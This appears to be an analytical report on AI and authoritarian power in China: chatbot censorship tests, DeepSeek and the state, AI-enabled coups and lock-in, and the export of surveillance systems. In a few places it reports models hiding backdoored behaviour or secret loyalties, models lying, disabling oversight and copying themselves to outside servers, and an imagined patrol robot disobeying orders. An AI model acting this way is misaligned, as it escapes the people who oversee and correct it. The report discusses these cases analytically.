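| The model's answers across all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
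| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The company must draw the 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and keep two more banks of at least 500 questions each for the refusal tests. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords. The last test in the table prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses every question. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model must be able to discuss the Party in an approved way instead of just changing the subject.

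Under the thresholds, a model can answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass. If users asked it a million such questions a day, that error rate would produce 50,000 forbidden answers. A model that refused only 93 percent of forbidden questions would still pass about one test in ten by luck, and a company can test more than once. This helps explain why companies add separate filters that delete an answer while the user is reading it.

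The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, not compulsory. But a company must register before it can offer a chatbot to the public, and following the standard is the obvious way to prepare. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) questions how closely companies will follow such standards while they rush to release new models. The 2023 rules also exempt models that an organisation uses only internally, which covers many police and military systems.

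### DeepSeek becomes a national champion

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, its founder Liang Wenfeng attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang. On 17 February he, Jack Ma and the heads of Tencent, Huawei and the robot maker Unitree were among the entrepreneurs in the Great Hall of the People when Xi Jinping promised support for private business. Xi told them it was a good time for private companies to show their talents, and urged them to be patriotic and promote common prosperity.

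The meeting marked the end of the open campaign against technology companies. It also showed how much the Party's approval had come to matter. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, was not seen there, and Baidu's shares fell about 7 percent in Hong Kong that day.

Local governments then rushed to install DeepSeek's models, but the company's closeness to the state also exposed it to industrial policy. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical problems forced it to go back to Nvidia's for training and delayed the release. If the report is right, the policy slowed the company the state most wanted to succeed.

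DeepSeek took in substantial state money in October 2026, when its second funding round raised 105.5 billion yuan, nearly US$16 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors included some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. State investors supplied 27 percent of the money, up from 2 percent in the first round, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西, which relayed the details. These state investors included the phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom and the insurer China Life. Tencent put in 10 billion yuan, ten times as much as the national AI fund.

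The state investors' quarter of the money does not give them a quarter of the votes. Liang secured his control by leading the first round himself (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). There are also no reports of the state having special rights like those it has at Weibo. For now, the state investors have a source of information and a claim on profits, and DeepSeek has another 28 billion yuan for chips.

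DeepSeek's closeness to the Party has not protected it from regulators. In September 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had been sending sensitive user data to its Claude models. The Cyberspace Administration then began investigating both companies, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. Stan (2026) notes in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that the investigation does not focus on Alibaba, although Alibaba's campaign was larger. The regulator has announced no result.

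### Keeping people and models in China

Manus, a popular AI agent, posed a different problem for the Party because its makers left China. They had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when they launched it in March 2025. That summer they moved the company to Singapore and laid off staff in China, and in December the American company Meta bought it for more than US$2 billion.

Beijing still had power over Manus after the company moved its headquarters abroad. The NDRC ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, as China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were looking for US$1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). In August Manus announced that it would become independent again, in what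 China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called a rare unwinding of a high-profile deal.

The Party has also made it harder for people at technology companies to leave China. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel abroad. In September it reported that officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk connects the change to State Council rules that took effect on 15 September and let officials stop anyone who might endanger the security of China's industry or technology from leaving. One reported purpose is to prevent technology from leaking through relatives, but founders will also think harder before defying a regulator if their children need permission to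 go on holiday abroad.

On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), exporters could need approval for models with at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size. The proposal would also ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data.

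The proposal leaves companies plenty of room to sell. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and that technology companies have already published would be exempt. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another AI company, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a state media account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Officials have a strong reason to be careful, since Chinese models accounted for over half of the world's token use in February 2026, according to a count Wang cites.

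In their campaign between 2020 and 2022, regulators restricted what large companies could do in China. With the measures of 2026, they mostly try to keep people, technology and ownership from leaving the country while the companies grow there. This slows growth less in the short term, but it gives ambitious engineers a reason to leave early, before anyone considers them important enough to need permission.

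### Has control prevented a rival?

No technology founder has publicly challenged the Party since Ma's speech. Several stepped back from running their companies in 2021, including the founders of ByteDance and the shopping platform Pinduoduo. This could mean that the Party has successfully controlled them, or that none of them ever wanted political power. Ma himself was a Party member, and his speech asked for looser financial rules rather than elections.

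The companies still quietly influence policy. The first draft of the generative AI rules, in April 2023, required training data and output to be true and accurate, which no company could guarantee. Singer and Sheehan describe how scholars publicly suggested changes while Baidu and other companies lobbied in private. The final version that July was much softer. ChatGPT had recently shown that China was behind, and the economy was weak, so regulators needed the companies more than they had in 2021.

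The Party's control seems to have restricted founders' choices and prevented open opposition, but not bargaining. The Party's hold is weakest when it needs something quickly and only a few companies can make it.

The Party depends on those companies, but the extent of its dependence is easy to exaggerate. If the Party closed DeepSeek, cities that had installed its open-weight models could keep running them and turn to Alibaba or Moonshot for newer ones. Losing all the leading companies at once would be far worse. Competition between them therefore protects the Party as well as customers, and a merger of the strongest would make the Party more vulnerable.

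### What stronger models would change

More capable models could strengthen the companies. Training them takes more money and chips, so fewer companies may be able to compete. If officials let AI agents handle complaints and investigations, the companies that make them will understand parts of the government's work better than the officials do. A company could also hide instructions in a model. Researchers have trained models with hidden behaviour that ordinary safety training failed to remove, and a test of 1,000 questions about political content would be unlikely to find such behaviour.

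The state controls the land, electricity and permission to operate that technology companies need, and it can arrest their founders. AI also makes it easier to supervise the companies that build it, because inspectors can use it to search their contracts, code and staff messages.

The greatest change may be in how much the state depends on engineers. Today a government that seized an AI company would get its computers and a finished model, but it might lose the people who could build the next one. This gives skilled staff some bargaining power and partly explains why officials want to know when they travel. If AI does most of the research itself, rulers and founders would both need far fewer engineers, but only rulers have a police force they could use to take over the company.

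Over the next few years, stronger models will probably help the Party more than they help China's technology companies, as long as several companies keep competing and officials can check what they buy. If a company released a powerful model without registering it, or refused to hand over data, and went unpunished, that would be good evidence that power had shifted toward the companies. No such case is publicly known.

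## Whether AI makes a regime last longer

The Party has so far kept technology founders from turning against it. But the people who overthrow dictators are usually generals, ministers and others in the dictator's own circle, and seldom businessmen or even protesters. Street cameras do little to stop insiders.

### How dictators lose power

The best-known count is in the political scientist Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), which lists 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Svolik leaves out natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions, because in those cases the leader may have gone willingly. He could establish what happened to 303 of the 316.

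| How the leader lost power | Leaders | What surveillance of the public can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | Very little, since the plotters may run the surveillance |
| A popular uprising removed him | 32 | A good deal, if the police act on what they see |
| He stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | Something, by keeping the pressure from building |
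| Someone assassinated him | 20 | Something against outsiders, little against a bodyguard |
| A foreign power removed him | 16 | Almost nothing |

So even perfect surveillance of the public would have helped with only about a fifth of these cases, plus some of the assassinations. A ruler can also use the software to monitor his own generals, but then he has to trust whoever operates it.

A regime can survive the fall of its leader. After Leonid Brezhnev and his allies removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, the Soviet Communist Party stayed in power for another 27 years. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) calculated that researchers who treat every change of leader as a change of regime underestimate the stability of autocracies by about 50 percent.

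Protest matters more if we count regimes. Of the 198 autocratic regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, coups ended about a third and protests 16 percent. Of the 44 that fell between 2000 and 2017, coups ended about 9 percent and protests 23 percent. Another 19 of the 44 lost power through elections, many of which followed mass protests. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, suggest that the end of the Cold War helped make coups rarer. Military regimes made up 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990, but less than 10 percent when the paper was written. Surveillance of the public therefore addresses a danger that has grown. China's rulers do not need AI to avoid losing power through elections, because they hold no competitive national ones.

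### Do regimes with more digital repression last longer?

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compares digital repression with the survival of autocratic regimes across countries from 2001 to 2017. It measures digital repression with an index that combines experts' ratings of six government practices: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media; filtering and shutting down the internet; and replacing foreign social media with state-controlled services. Over that period, 41 regimes collapsed for reasons other than foreign invasion, or about 3.8 percent a year.

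The political scientists used each regime's score from the previous year. Otherwise the collapse could have affected the score, as it did in Tunisia, where digital repression dropped after protesters overthrew Zine El Abidine Ben Ali in 2011.

The first analysis compared regimes, adjusting for income, technical capacity, citizens' online activity, the type of regime and its age. A regime that scored one point higher on the digital repression index, slightly more than a standard deviation, had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. That would be a large effect if digital repression caused it. Lowering the yearly risk from the average of 3.7 percent to 2.4 percent would increase the time it takes for half of all regimes to fall from about 18 years to about 29. But the result was not statistically significant under two other standard methods.

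They then asked whether a regime became safer when its own score rose. Here the estimated effect was close to zero and not significant.

The difference between these results suggests that stable regimes may simply buy more technology. A ruling party with loyal officials and a steady income can build a national firewall, but might have survived just as long without one. Frantz and colleagues adjusted for income and technical capacity, but not for party discipline or the army's loyalty. The association disappears when each regime is compared with its own past, which removes the effect of lasting differences like these.

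But digital repression could still help regimes survive, despite the near-zero result. Governments often buy surveillance after unrest, as Chinese police did, so a regime's score may rise just when the regime is most likely to collapse. With only 41 collapses, a modest benefit would also be hard to detect. If digital repression prevented one in ten of the collapses caused by protest, which make up about 23 percent of all collapses, the yearly risk of collapse would fall only from 3.8 to about 3.7 percent.

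Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright sounded much more confident in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* (2020), a Foreign Affairs article in which they wrote that digital autocracies had grown "far more durable" than their less technologically savvy peers. They also pointed out that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 years since. The decline of military regimes could explain part of that increase. Weber goes a little further, writing that research "has shown" that regimes relying on digital repression last longer. The working paper supports only a shaky association between digital repression and durability, based on differences between regimes.

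Some high-scoring regimes have lasted and others have fallen. North Korea's has the highest average score in the data and is still in power, but it was already more than fifty years old when the ratings began. Tunisia under Ben Ali had the third-highest score, above China's, and he was overthrown in 2011. Sudan, Bangladesh and Syria all scored in the top quarter. Sudan's ruler fell in 2019 and those of Bangladesh and Syria in 2024, after the data end.

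Frantz and colleagues also found that torture and political killing tended to rise when a dictatorship increased its digital repression. They think better information makes violence easier to target. If so, rulers who use the technology still need people willing to commit violence.

### The guard problem

People who can commit violence for a ruler can also turn on him. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's communist dictator, called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another city. The crowd of about 100,000 turned against him. When promising higher salaries failed, he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. As protests spread across the country, the army stopped using force against the population. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and soldiers executed him and his wife after a summary trial.

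Surveillance would not have saved him, since he could see the crowd from his balcony. He needed soldiers to keep obeying, and no technology of the time could replace them.

Svolik explains why rulers cannot solve this problem with a contract. No independent court can make a dictator keep a promise to share power with his generals, or make the generals keep their promises to him. Each side relies on the threat of force. A ruler can split his forces, rotate commanders or overpay them, but divided forces fight less well and overpaying commanders is expensive.

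The allies' ability to remove the ruler is also the only thing that reliably stops him from taking all the power. If he wins several contests with them, he may become too strong for them to threaten, as Stalin did with his purges and Mao did after 1958. Such rulers mostly leave office through death, invasion or an uprising.

AI gives a ruler an advantage over rivals within the regime. Software that reads officials' messages and records whom they meet could expose a plot when only two generals have discussed it. This would probably help individual leaders stay in office longer. It would not necessarily help their regimes last, because allies who cannot threaten a leader also cannot make him drop a disastrous policy. For example, historians date the start of Mao's habit of overriding his colleagues to the year the Great Leap Forward began.

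### Replacing the guards

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could end rulers' dependence on human cooperation. Today, a president who wants to use the army against parliament needs thousands of people to go along with him, and many may refuse. If AI systems flew the drones, guarded the prisons and ran the ministries, he would no longer need those people.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways in which a small group could seize power with AI. A leader could openly deploy systems that obey him personally. Developers could give a model a secret loyalty, which it would keep when the army or government adopted it. Or a small group could have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

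To make an existing regime last, a ruler would need four things to be true:

1. Machines can do the necessary physical and office work, including guarding and repairing the machines.
2. They obey the ruler even when an order is illegal or cruel.
3. Nobody else can change their instructions.
4. The human guards let the ruler replace them while they still have the weapons.

People discuss the last of these less than the others, but it could be the hardest. An officer who watches robots replace his colleagues has a reason to join a coup before they replace him too. But a clever ruler would introduce the machines slowly, as help for overworked officers, who might not think any single purchase was worth a coup.

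Even if all four are true, the ruler is not safe from insiders. The plotters in Svolik's 205 cases had to persuade others to join them or at least stand aside. If one security chief and two engineers could redirect an automated army, they would have fewer people to persuade and fewer who might betray them.

Copies of the same model are also more likely than soldiers to fail together. Suppose a ruler has 100 units of soldiers, and each unit has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing an order. About ten will refuse, and he will probably survive with the other 90. If copies of one model control all 100 units, a flaw or hidden instruction could make every unit refuse at once. The ruler might accept a 1 percent chance of this, but if it happened, he would have no obedient units left.

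### Locking a regime in

Some writers go further and argue that technology could make a regime practically permanent. The economist Bryan Caplan made an early version of this argument in a book chapter on totalitarianism, which he summarised on Econlib (2005). He argued that totalitarian regimes can last if each leader hands power to someone who shares his beliefs. But a regime with freer rivals must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn undermines those beliefs. Caplan therefore thought the two great dangers were technology that solves the problem of succession and movement towards a world government.

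He later wrote on Econlib (2008) that a world totalitarian government had a 5 percent chance of emerging within a thousand years and then lasting for a thousand years or more. He called this a guess that involved a lot of complexity. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, rates the risk lower in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. Such a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance and political and social change.

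*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and adds three premises.

With AI, an institution could store its goals without losing information. A constitution leaves much unsaid, and after its authors die, nobody can ask them what they meant. A stored AI mind could answer questions about new cases, and computers can correct storage errors by comparing several copies. If each of three copies independently has a 1 percent chance of an error at a given point in the data, a majority vote among them is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time. More copies reduce the risk further.

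They also need AI systems that pursue these goals faithfully and keep doing so as they learn. Finnveden and colleagues consider this less certain than the other premises but probably achievable, because a dominant institution could take its time, test its systems in thousands of simulated crises and avoid building anything much smarter than a human. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI, which has had no time to drift, and brief it on the situation. Majority votes among copies would correct for random drift, but not for a mistake that all the copies shared.

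Finally, those who hold most of the world's economic and military power would have to agree to set up this institution and let it defend itself. It would then avoid the usual causes of collapse, because it would have no foreign rivals, ageing leaders or human soldiers. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They argue that this is feasible but don't claim it is likely, and they note that a world might also lock in something good, such as basic human rights.

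It is unclear how much death and succession have mattered in the past. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, since most dictators fall before old age matters, but the few who rule until they die can be succeeded by people with very different views.

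### A bad economy or a bad decision

The last premise of the lock-in argument clearly does not hold for China, which produces about a fifth of the world's output, has powerful rivals and depends on foreign trade. Its officials and their children can therefore still compare it with other countries. A more modest claim, that AI will help the Party survive some decades longer than it otherwise would, deserves closer examination.

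Weber argues that if the Party stops delivering prosperity, no number of robots, drones and cameras will contain the unrest. This seems too strong, since the North Korean regime survived a famine in the 1990s and Cuba's survived the loss of its Soviet subsidies, both with much worse technology than China has. A slump might hurt the Party less through unrest than by leaving local governments unable to pay their police. AI could help by doing some of the work of police who strike over unpaid wages, although the companies that maintain it may also stop work.

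Weber is more convincing about mistakes by the leadership, which he calls the Party's greatest vulnerability. Surveillance can even make such mistakes worse. Without it, the party-state would probably have had to reverse zero-covid sooner, before so much anger built up.

A durable regime therefore has to keep power while changing almost everything else. In principle, AI could help with both if leaders gave it the goal of keeping the Party in power and let it criticise their policies. But a leader may not want to hear that his own policy is the main threat to the Party's rule.

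### The 2027 congress

The Party will hold its 21st congress in the second half of 2027, when Xi Jinping will be 74. Damien Ma's *The Politics of Discipline Will Define China's 2027 "Campaign" Season* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) assumes that Xi will have a fourth term. The leadership has removed four members of the Politburo, the Party's second-highest body, in about a year. Two of them, Zhang Youxia and He Weidong, were generals. Five of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces, are still empty.

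The purges look like the work of a leader who takes the guard problem seriously. Ma sees them mainly as part of a permanent system of discipline, which the leadership also uses to choose the next generation of officials. Both explanations can be true, because a system that investigates corrupt generals can also remove dangerous ones.

The empty seats make it harder for senior commanders to organise against Xi. They also mean that if he died suddenly, the Party would have few people with the standing to take command. Naming an heir would reduce that danger but create a possible rival around whom dissatisfied officials could gather while Xi was still alive.

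AI does not solve the problem of succession. It can check a candidate's bank records and perhaps detect disloyalty, but it cannot make other ambitious people accept him as leader. If Xi left no agreed successor, the surveillance system would work for whoever controlled its user accounts, and two factions might each order the police to arrest the other.

The Party has survived a disorderly succession before. Less than a month after Mao died in 1976, his successor, Hua Guofeng, had Mao's widow and three of her allies arrested, and within a few years Deng Xiaoping took power from Hua. The regime lasted, but its economic policies changed radically. Another such succession could leave the Party in power but undo much of what Xi wants to preserve.

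### Who controls the screens

Beijing wants platforms that show the leadership everything at once, but a faction that captured such a platform could also use it. China's fragmented bureaucracy gives some protection against this. A plotter who controls one agency's data cannot see what the others are doing, and Pei thinks the Party keeps rival security agencies for this reason. As AI combines the agencies' records, the leadership gains a better view but loses some of that protection.

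This danger is plausible in China. Zhou Yongkang, who oversaw the country's police and courts until 2012, later received a life sentence for corruption and leaking state secrets. Xi purged him without a public struggle, which suggests that having run the security apparatus was not enough to protect him once he had retired. A future security chief who had better tools and was still in office might be harder to remove.

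Connected systems also give saboteurs more to attack. In 2022 an anonymous seller offered what appeared to be Shanghai police records on about a billion people. The leak did not stop the police from working, but someone with similar access could delete a watchlist, or quietly change it so that officers followed the wrong people. Such sabotage would harm an automated police force more than one whose officers know their districts.

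### Assistants or deciders

The AI may also disobey. Weber points out that some language models have already lied, disabled their oversight mechanisms or moved themselves to outside servers. He imagines a patrol robot that has become very good at pursuing people and ignores an officer's order to hold back because it seems inefficient. A similar failure in a system that coordinates a whole city would be far more dangerous.

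A less dramatic risk is that officers come to rely on the software so much that they forget how to manage without it.

The Chinese police maxim "digital assistants, not digital deciders" is meant to keep humans in charge. This is sensible while AI is unreliable, but it preserves the guard problem, because the ruler still depends on officers who may refuse orders. An officer who can overrule a machine when it makes a mistake can also overrule it when it correctly carries out the ruler's orders. If the police drop the maxim, officers can no longer block an order to shoot, but they also lose the ability to stop a machine that shoots without an order.

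In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a person who seizes power with AI would probably make it very easy for the AI to seize power from him. He would have to trust it with the means to take over and could not easily use people to keep it in check. A Chinese leader who replaced his police and army with machines would be in the same position. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge the risk, warning that misaligned AI could end up ruling instead of humans if nobody learns to make AI reliably pursue its assigned goals.

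Better methods for controlling AI would therefore also help a dictator, because he could more safely dismiss officers who might one day refuse his orders. For now, he still needs those officers because police robots cannot arrest anyone.

### What decades of stability can show

The People's Republic turned 77 in October 2026, and Soviet communism lasted 74 years. A regime with the average collapse risk of 3.8 percent a year would have about a 5 percent chance of lasting 77 years. The Party's rule is therefore probably sturdier than average, even allowing for the extra attention people pay to regimes that survive.

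But the Party spent most of those years without AI. Its police have had large face recognition systems for roughly a decade. An average regime has a 68 percent chance of surviving any decade. If AI halved the yearly risk, the chance would rise to about 83 percent. Survival is more likely than not either way, so we can learn very little from China's last ten years about whether AI helped.

If the Party survived another thirty years, that record alone would only rule out a yearly risk of collapse above roughly 10 percent, and hardly anyone believes its risk is that high. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime needs a yearly risk of about 0.07 percent. Confirming a risk that low just by waiting would take more than 4,000 years without a collapse.

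One crisis could provide better evidence than decades of calm about whether AI helps a regime survive. The clearest evidence would come if officers refused to disperse a crowd, as Romania's soldiers did, and machines dispersed it anyway. A struggle over Xi's succession could also be revealing, especially if the winner controlled the surveillance system but had little support in the army.

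## What happened when other states bought Chinese systems

Dozens of other governments have bought some of China's technology, and few have anything like the Party's organisation. Their experience can show how well the technology works without the Party, which China's own history cannot, so it is a better test of whether China is a template for other states.

### What Chinese companies sell

The best-known product is the safe city system, a package of cameras, command centre and analysis software for a city or national police force. It often includes face recognition and number plate readers. Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited a 2026 study of 11 African buyers, says in CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent* that the companies selling these systems usually add training and technical support.

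Geedge Networks sells equipment for filtering a whole country's internet traffic. Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's national firewall, founded the company in 2018. According to leaked documents described in Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), its clients include Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* reports that operators in Myanmar use the equipment to monitor up to 81 million connections at once.

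Other Chinese companies provide data centres and training. In 2021, Senegal opened a government data centre built with Huawei's help and a Chinese loan. According to Weber, Meiya Pico, which makes tools for extracting data from phones and computers, has trained police in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand.

Chinese language models are also spreading abroad. Ninsiima (2026), in *How China-Africa Relations Are Shaping the Geopolitics of AI*, lists their growing use as one of China's most important AI ties with Africa, alongside minerals and investment in digital infrastructure. Many of these models are open-weight, so a police force could add one to an old camera system without signing a contract. But nearly all the evidence about how buyers have used Chinese surveillance technology concerns cameras and filters.

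### From the loan to the repairs

A safe city system often begins with a cheap loan. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives an example in which China Eximbank, a state bank, lends US$250 million on condition that the borrower buys cameras from Hikvision and a command centre from Huawei or ZTE. The companies install the system and train the police, who then run it, while the government repays the bank.

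At 2 percent interest over 20 years, such a loan would cost the government about US$15 million a year. Few outdoor cameras last 20 years, so the government would have to replace them before it had repaid the loan.

Weber lists other ways Chinese sellers make their equipment affordable, such as free trials and subsidised prices. Ecuador paid for some of its equipment with oil.

Kenya shows why the package appeals to buyers. In 2013, gunmen from the Somali group al-Shabaab killed dozens of people at the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi. Jili (2026), in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, argues that the government wanted a visible response and could get one from Huawei far sooner than through police reform. The government arranged the Eximbank loan hastily, which weakened competition and public scrutiny. Huawei says that it installed at least 1,800 cameras in Nairobi and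 that crime in the region fell by 46 percent. The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala* repeats the claim, but without a comparison area, the figure does not show that the cameras caused the fall.

The seller often stays involved for years. Wakabi warns that buyers come to depend on foreign companies for maintenance and upgrades. Global Voices reports that Geedge's employees in China manage clients' systems remotely, and that the company has shared data about clients' internet users with students at a Chinese research laboratory. A government that buys such a filter to monitor its own people may therefore let a foreign company monitor them too. Software updates can also give clients new features that Geedge first tested in China, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*.

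### Who buys

The political scientist Steven Feldstein made an early count in 2019 for the Carnegie Endowment. His index drew on about 1,300 sources covering 75 countries, but he had only one full-time researcher and some volunteers. He called the result a snapshot.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, checked Feldstein's sources and found that 313 of them described actual international deals. The economists then searched company websites and news reports for more, and found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, or about 15 percent of the total, followed by the United States with 215. Some of the buyers were private companies, and the economists knew the value of only about one deal in twenty.

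They divided the world's 100 largest economies into mature democracies and the rest, using a standard rating of political systems.

| Average number of deals per buying country, 2008–2021 | 48 mature democracies | 52 autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI overall as autocracies and weak democracies did. But they are mostly richer and buy more of almost everything, so Beraja and colleagues compared these deals with trade in other advanced products, such as robots and lasers. After adjusting for that trade, they found that China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, while American exports showed no such bias.

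Chinese aid does not explain the pattern, since countries that received more of it were no more likely to buy. American companies' ethical objections don't explain it either. Only three of the 23 American exporters had publicly banned such sales, and China's bias existed before the first ban in 2018, though it was smaller then.

Unrest explains some of the purchases. In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, an autocracy or weak democracy was about 7 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, though this estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level. After adjusting for trade, income and each country's own trend, the estimate rises to nearly 10 points and is just significant at the usual 5% level. Mature democracies did not buy more in years of unrest. Autocracies did not buy more surveillance AI from the United States in those years either,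 although they did buy more Chinese weapons.

The extra purchases came in the same year as the unrest. Large systems usually take longer than that to negotiate, so some governments may have hurried through deals they were already considering. The measure of unrest is also very broad, including official investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests.

Governments also have other motives for buying these systems. Jili lists crime, terrorism, weak police forces, tight budgets and public demand for visible action. A minister can sincerely want to catch robbers and also welcome cameras that cover opposition gatherings.

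### What followed the purchases

Beraja and colleagues also found that, among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw a larger decline in the quality of their elections, measured by such things as harassment of the opposition and media bias. They do not conclude that the technology caused the decline. A government that is tightening control may buy cameras and rig elections for the same reason. Purchases of American surveillance AI were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less precise.

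Only one of 21 countries that bought a lot during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 that bought little. With so few countries, a gap at least this large would appear nearly one time in five even if the purchases made no difference.

The 2026 study that Wakabi co-edited, published by the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, examined what 11 African governments got for their money. They had spent at least US$2 billion, according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Nigeria spent over US$470 million, Mauritius US$456 million and Kenya US$219 million. Mauritius, with about 1.3 million people, spent roughly US$350 per inhabitant, compared with about US$2 in Nigeria. The true total is higher, because much of the spending is secret and two of the countries had no figures.

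The researchers found no compelling evidence in any of the 11 countries that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime. This doesn't prove that the systems failed, because hardly anyone has evaluated them properly, except in Uganda.

### Uganda: cameras and too few detectives

Uganda's police bought a US$126 million camera system from Huawei, according to Reuters' *Uganda's cash-strapped cops spend $126 million on CCTV from Huawei* (2019). By August 2019, about 2,500 of the 3,200 cameras planned for greater Kampala were in place. The police had about half as many officers per head as the United Nations recommends, and only about 5,500 detectives in 2015, according to BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019). They hoped the footage would make up for the shortage.

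In *Effect of Police Closed Circuit Television Surveillance on Urban Crime and Violence*, Kyakulumbye, Waiswa and colleagues compared police crime figures for Kampala before and after cameras were installed with figures for Jinja, a region without cameras. They reported more convictions and more recovered vehicles. Reported crime also fell significantly where the cameras were, but some of it may have moved elsewhere. Méndez-Beck (2023) recounts in *Small Grants Spotlight* that, according to police officers, criminals left the city centre for the northern bypass and then moved to the outskirts once cameras went up there too.

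The study has obvious weaknesses. The crime figures came from the police, and Kyakulumbye had worked on the official evaluation of the cameras. The period after installation included 2020 and 2021, when a long covid curfew emptied the streets at night. The result is still believable, because a camera at a junction should help find a stolen car.

Opposition politicians had expected the cameras to be used against them, and one told Reuters they were "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us". In November 2020 protests broke out over the arrest of Bobi Wine, an opposition presidential candidate, and dozens of people died. Police used the cameras to find and arrest people who had taken part. Wakabi reports that Ugandan authorities still use them to identify and monitor protesters after protests have ended.

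In 2019 The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan officers get into Wine's private messages, which Huawei denied. Weber describes a similar case in Zambia, where Huawei engineers got into opposition members' phones after local officials had failed to. If these reports are right, the buyers got help from Huawei's engineers as well as equipment.

Ugandan law has done little to restrain this. Uganda passed a data protection act in 2019, but Wakabi says none of the 11 countries has laws that adequately protect people's rights from such systems.

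### Pakistan: a firewall with parts from four countries

Pakistan's security services are much larger and better organised than Uganda's, and the country filtered its internet before it bought a Chinese system. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) describes a national firewall that used technology from the Canadian company Sandvine in 2018. Geedge's technology replaced Sandvine's in 2023, and the new version also uses parts from Niagara Networks, an American company, and Thales, a French one. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), Thales says it has nothing to do with the surveillance function.

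The firewall blocks websites and VPNs, the software people use to get around such blocks. A separate system intercepts phone calls and messages. The German company Utimaco and the Emirati company Datafusion supplied most of its technology. Pakistan's telecommunications regulator makes phone companies install it, and the armed forces and the main intelligence agency use it. An officer who enters a phone number can follow that phone's location, calls and texts. If the person visits an encrypted website, the officer can see which site but not what the person reads there.

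Amnesty International says Pakistan's authorities can use the system to spy on more than four million people at a time. This is under 2 percent of Pakistanis, but far more than the number of journalists and opposition activists. One journalist told Amnesty that after he published a story on corruption, officials questioned people he had spoken to. He said he now goes months without talking to his family. Pakistani law requires a warrant for such surveillance, but the authorities often ignore this requirement.

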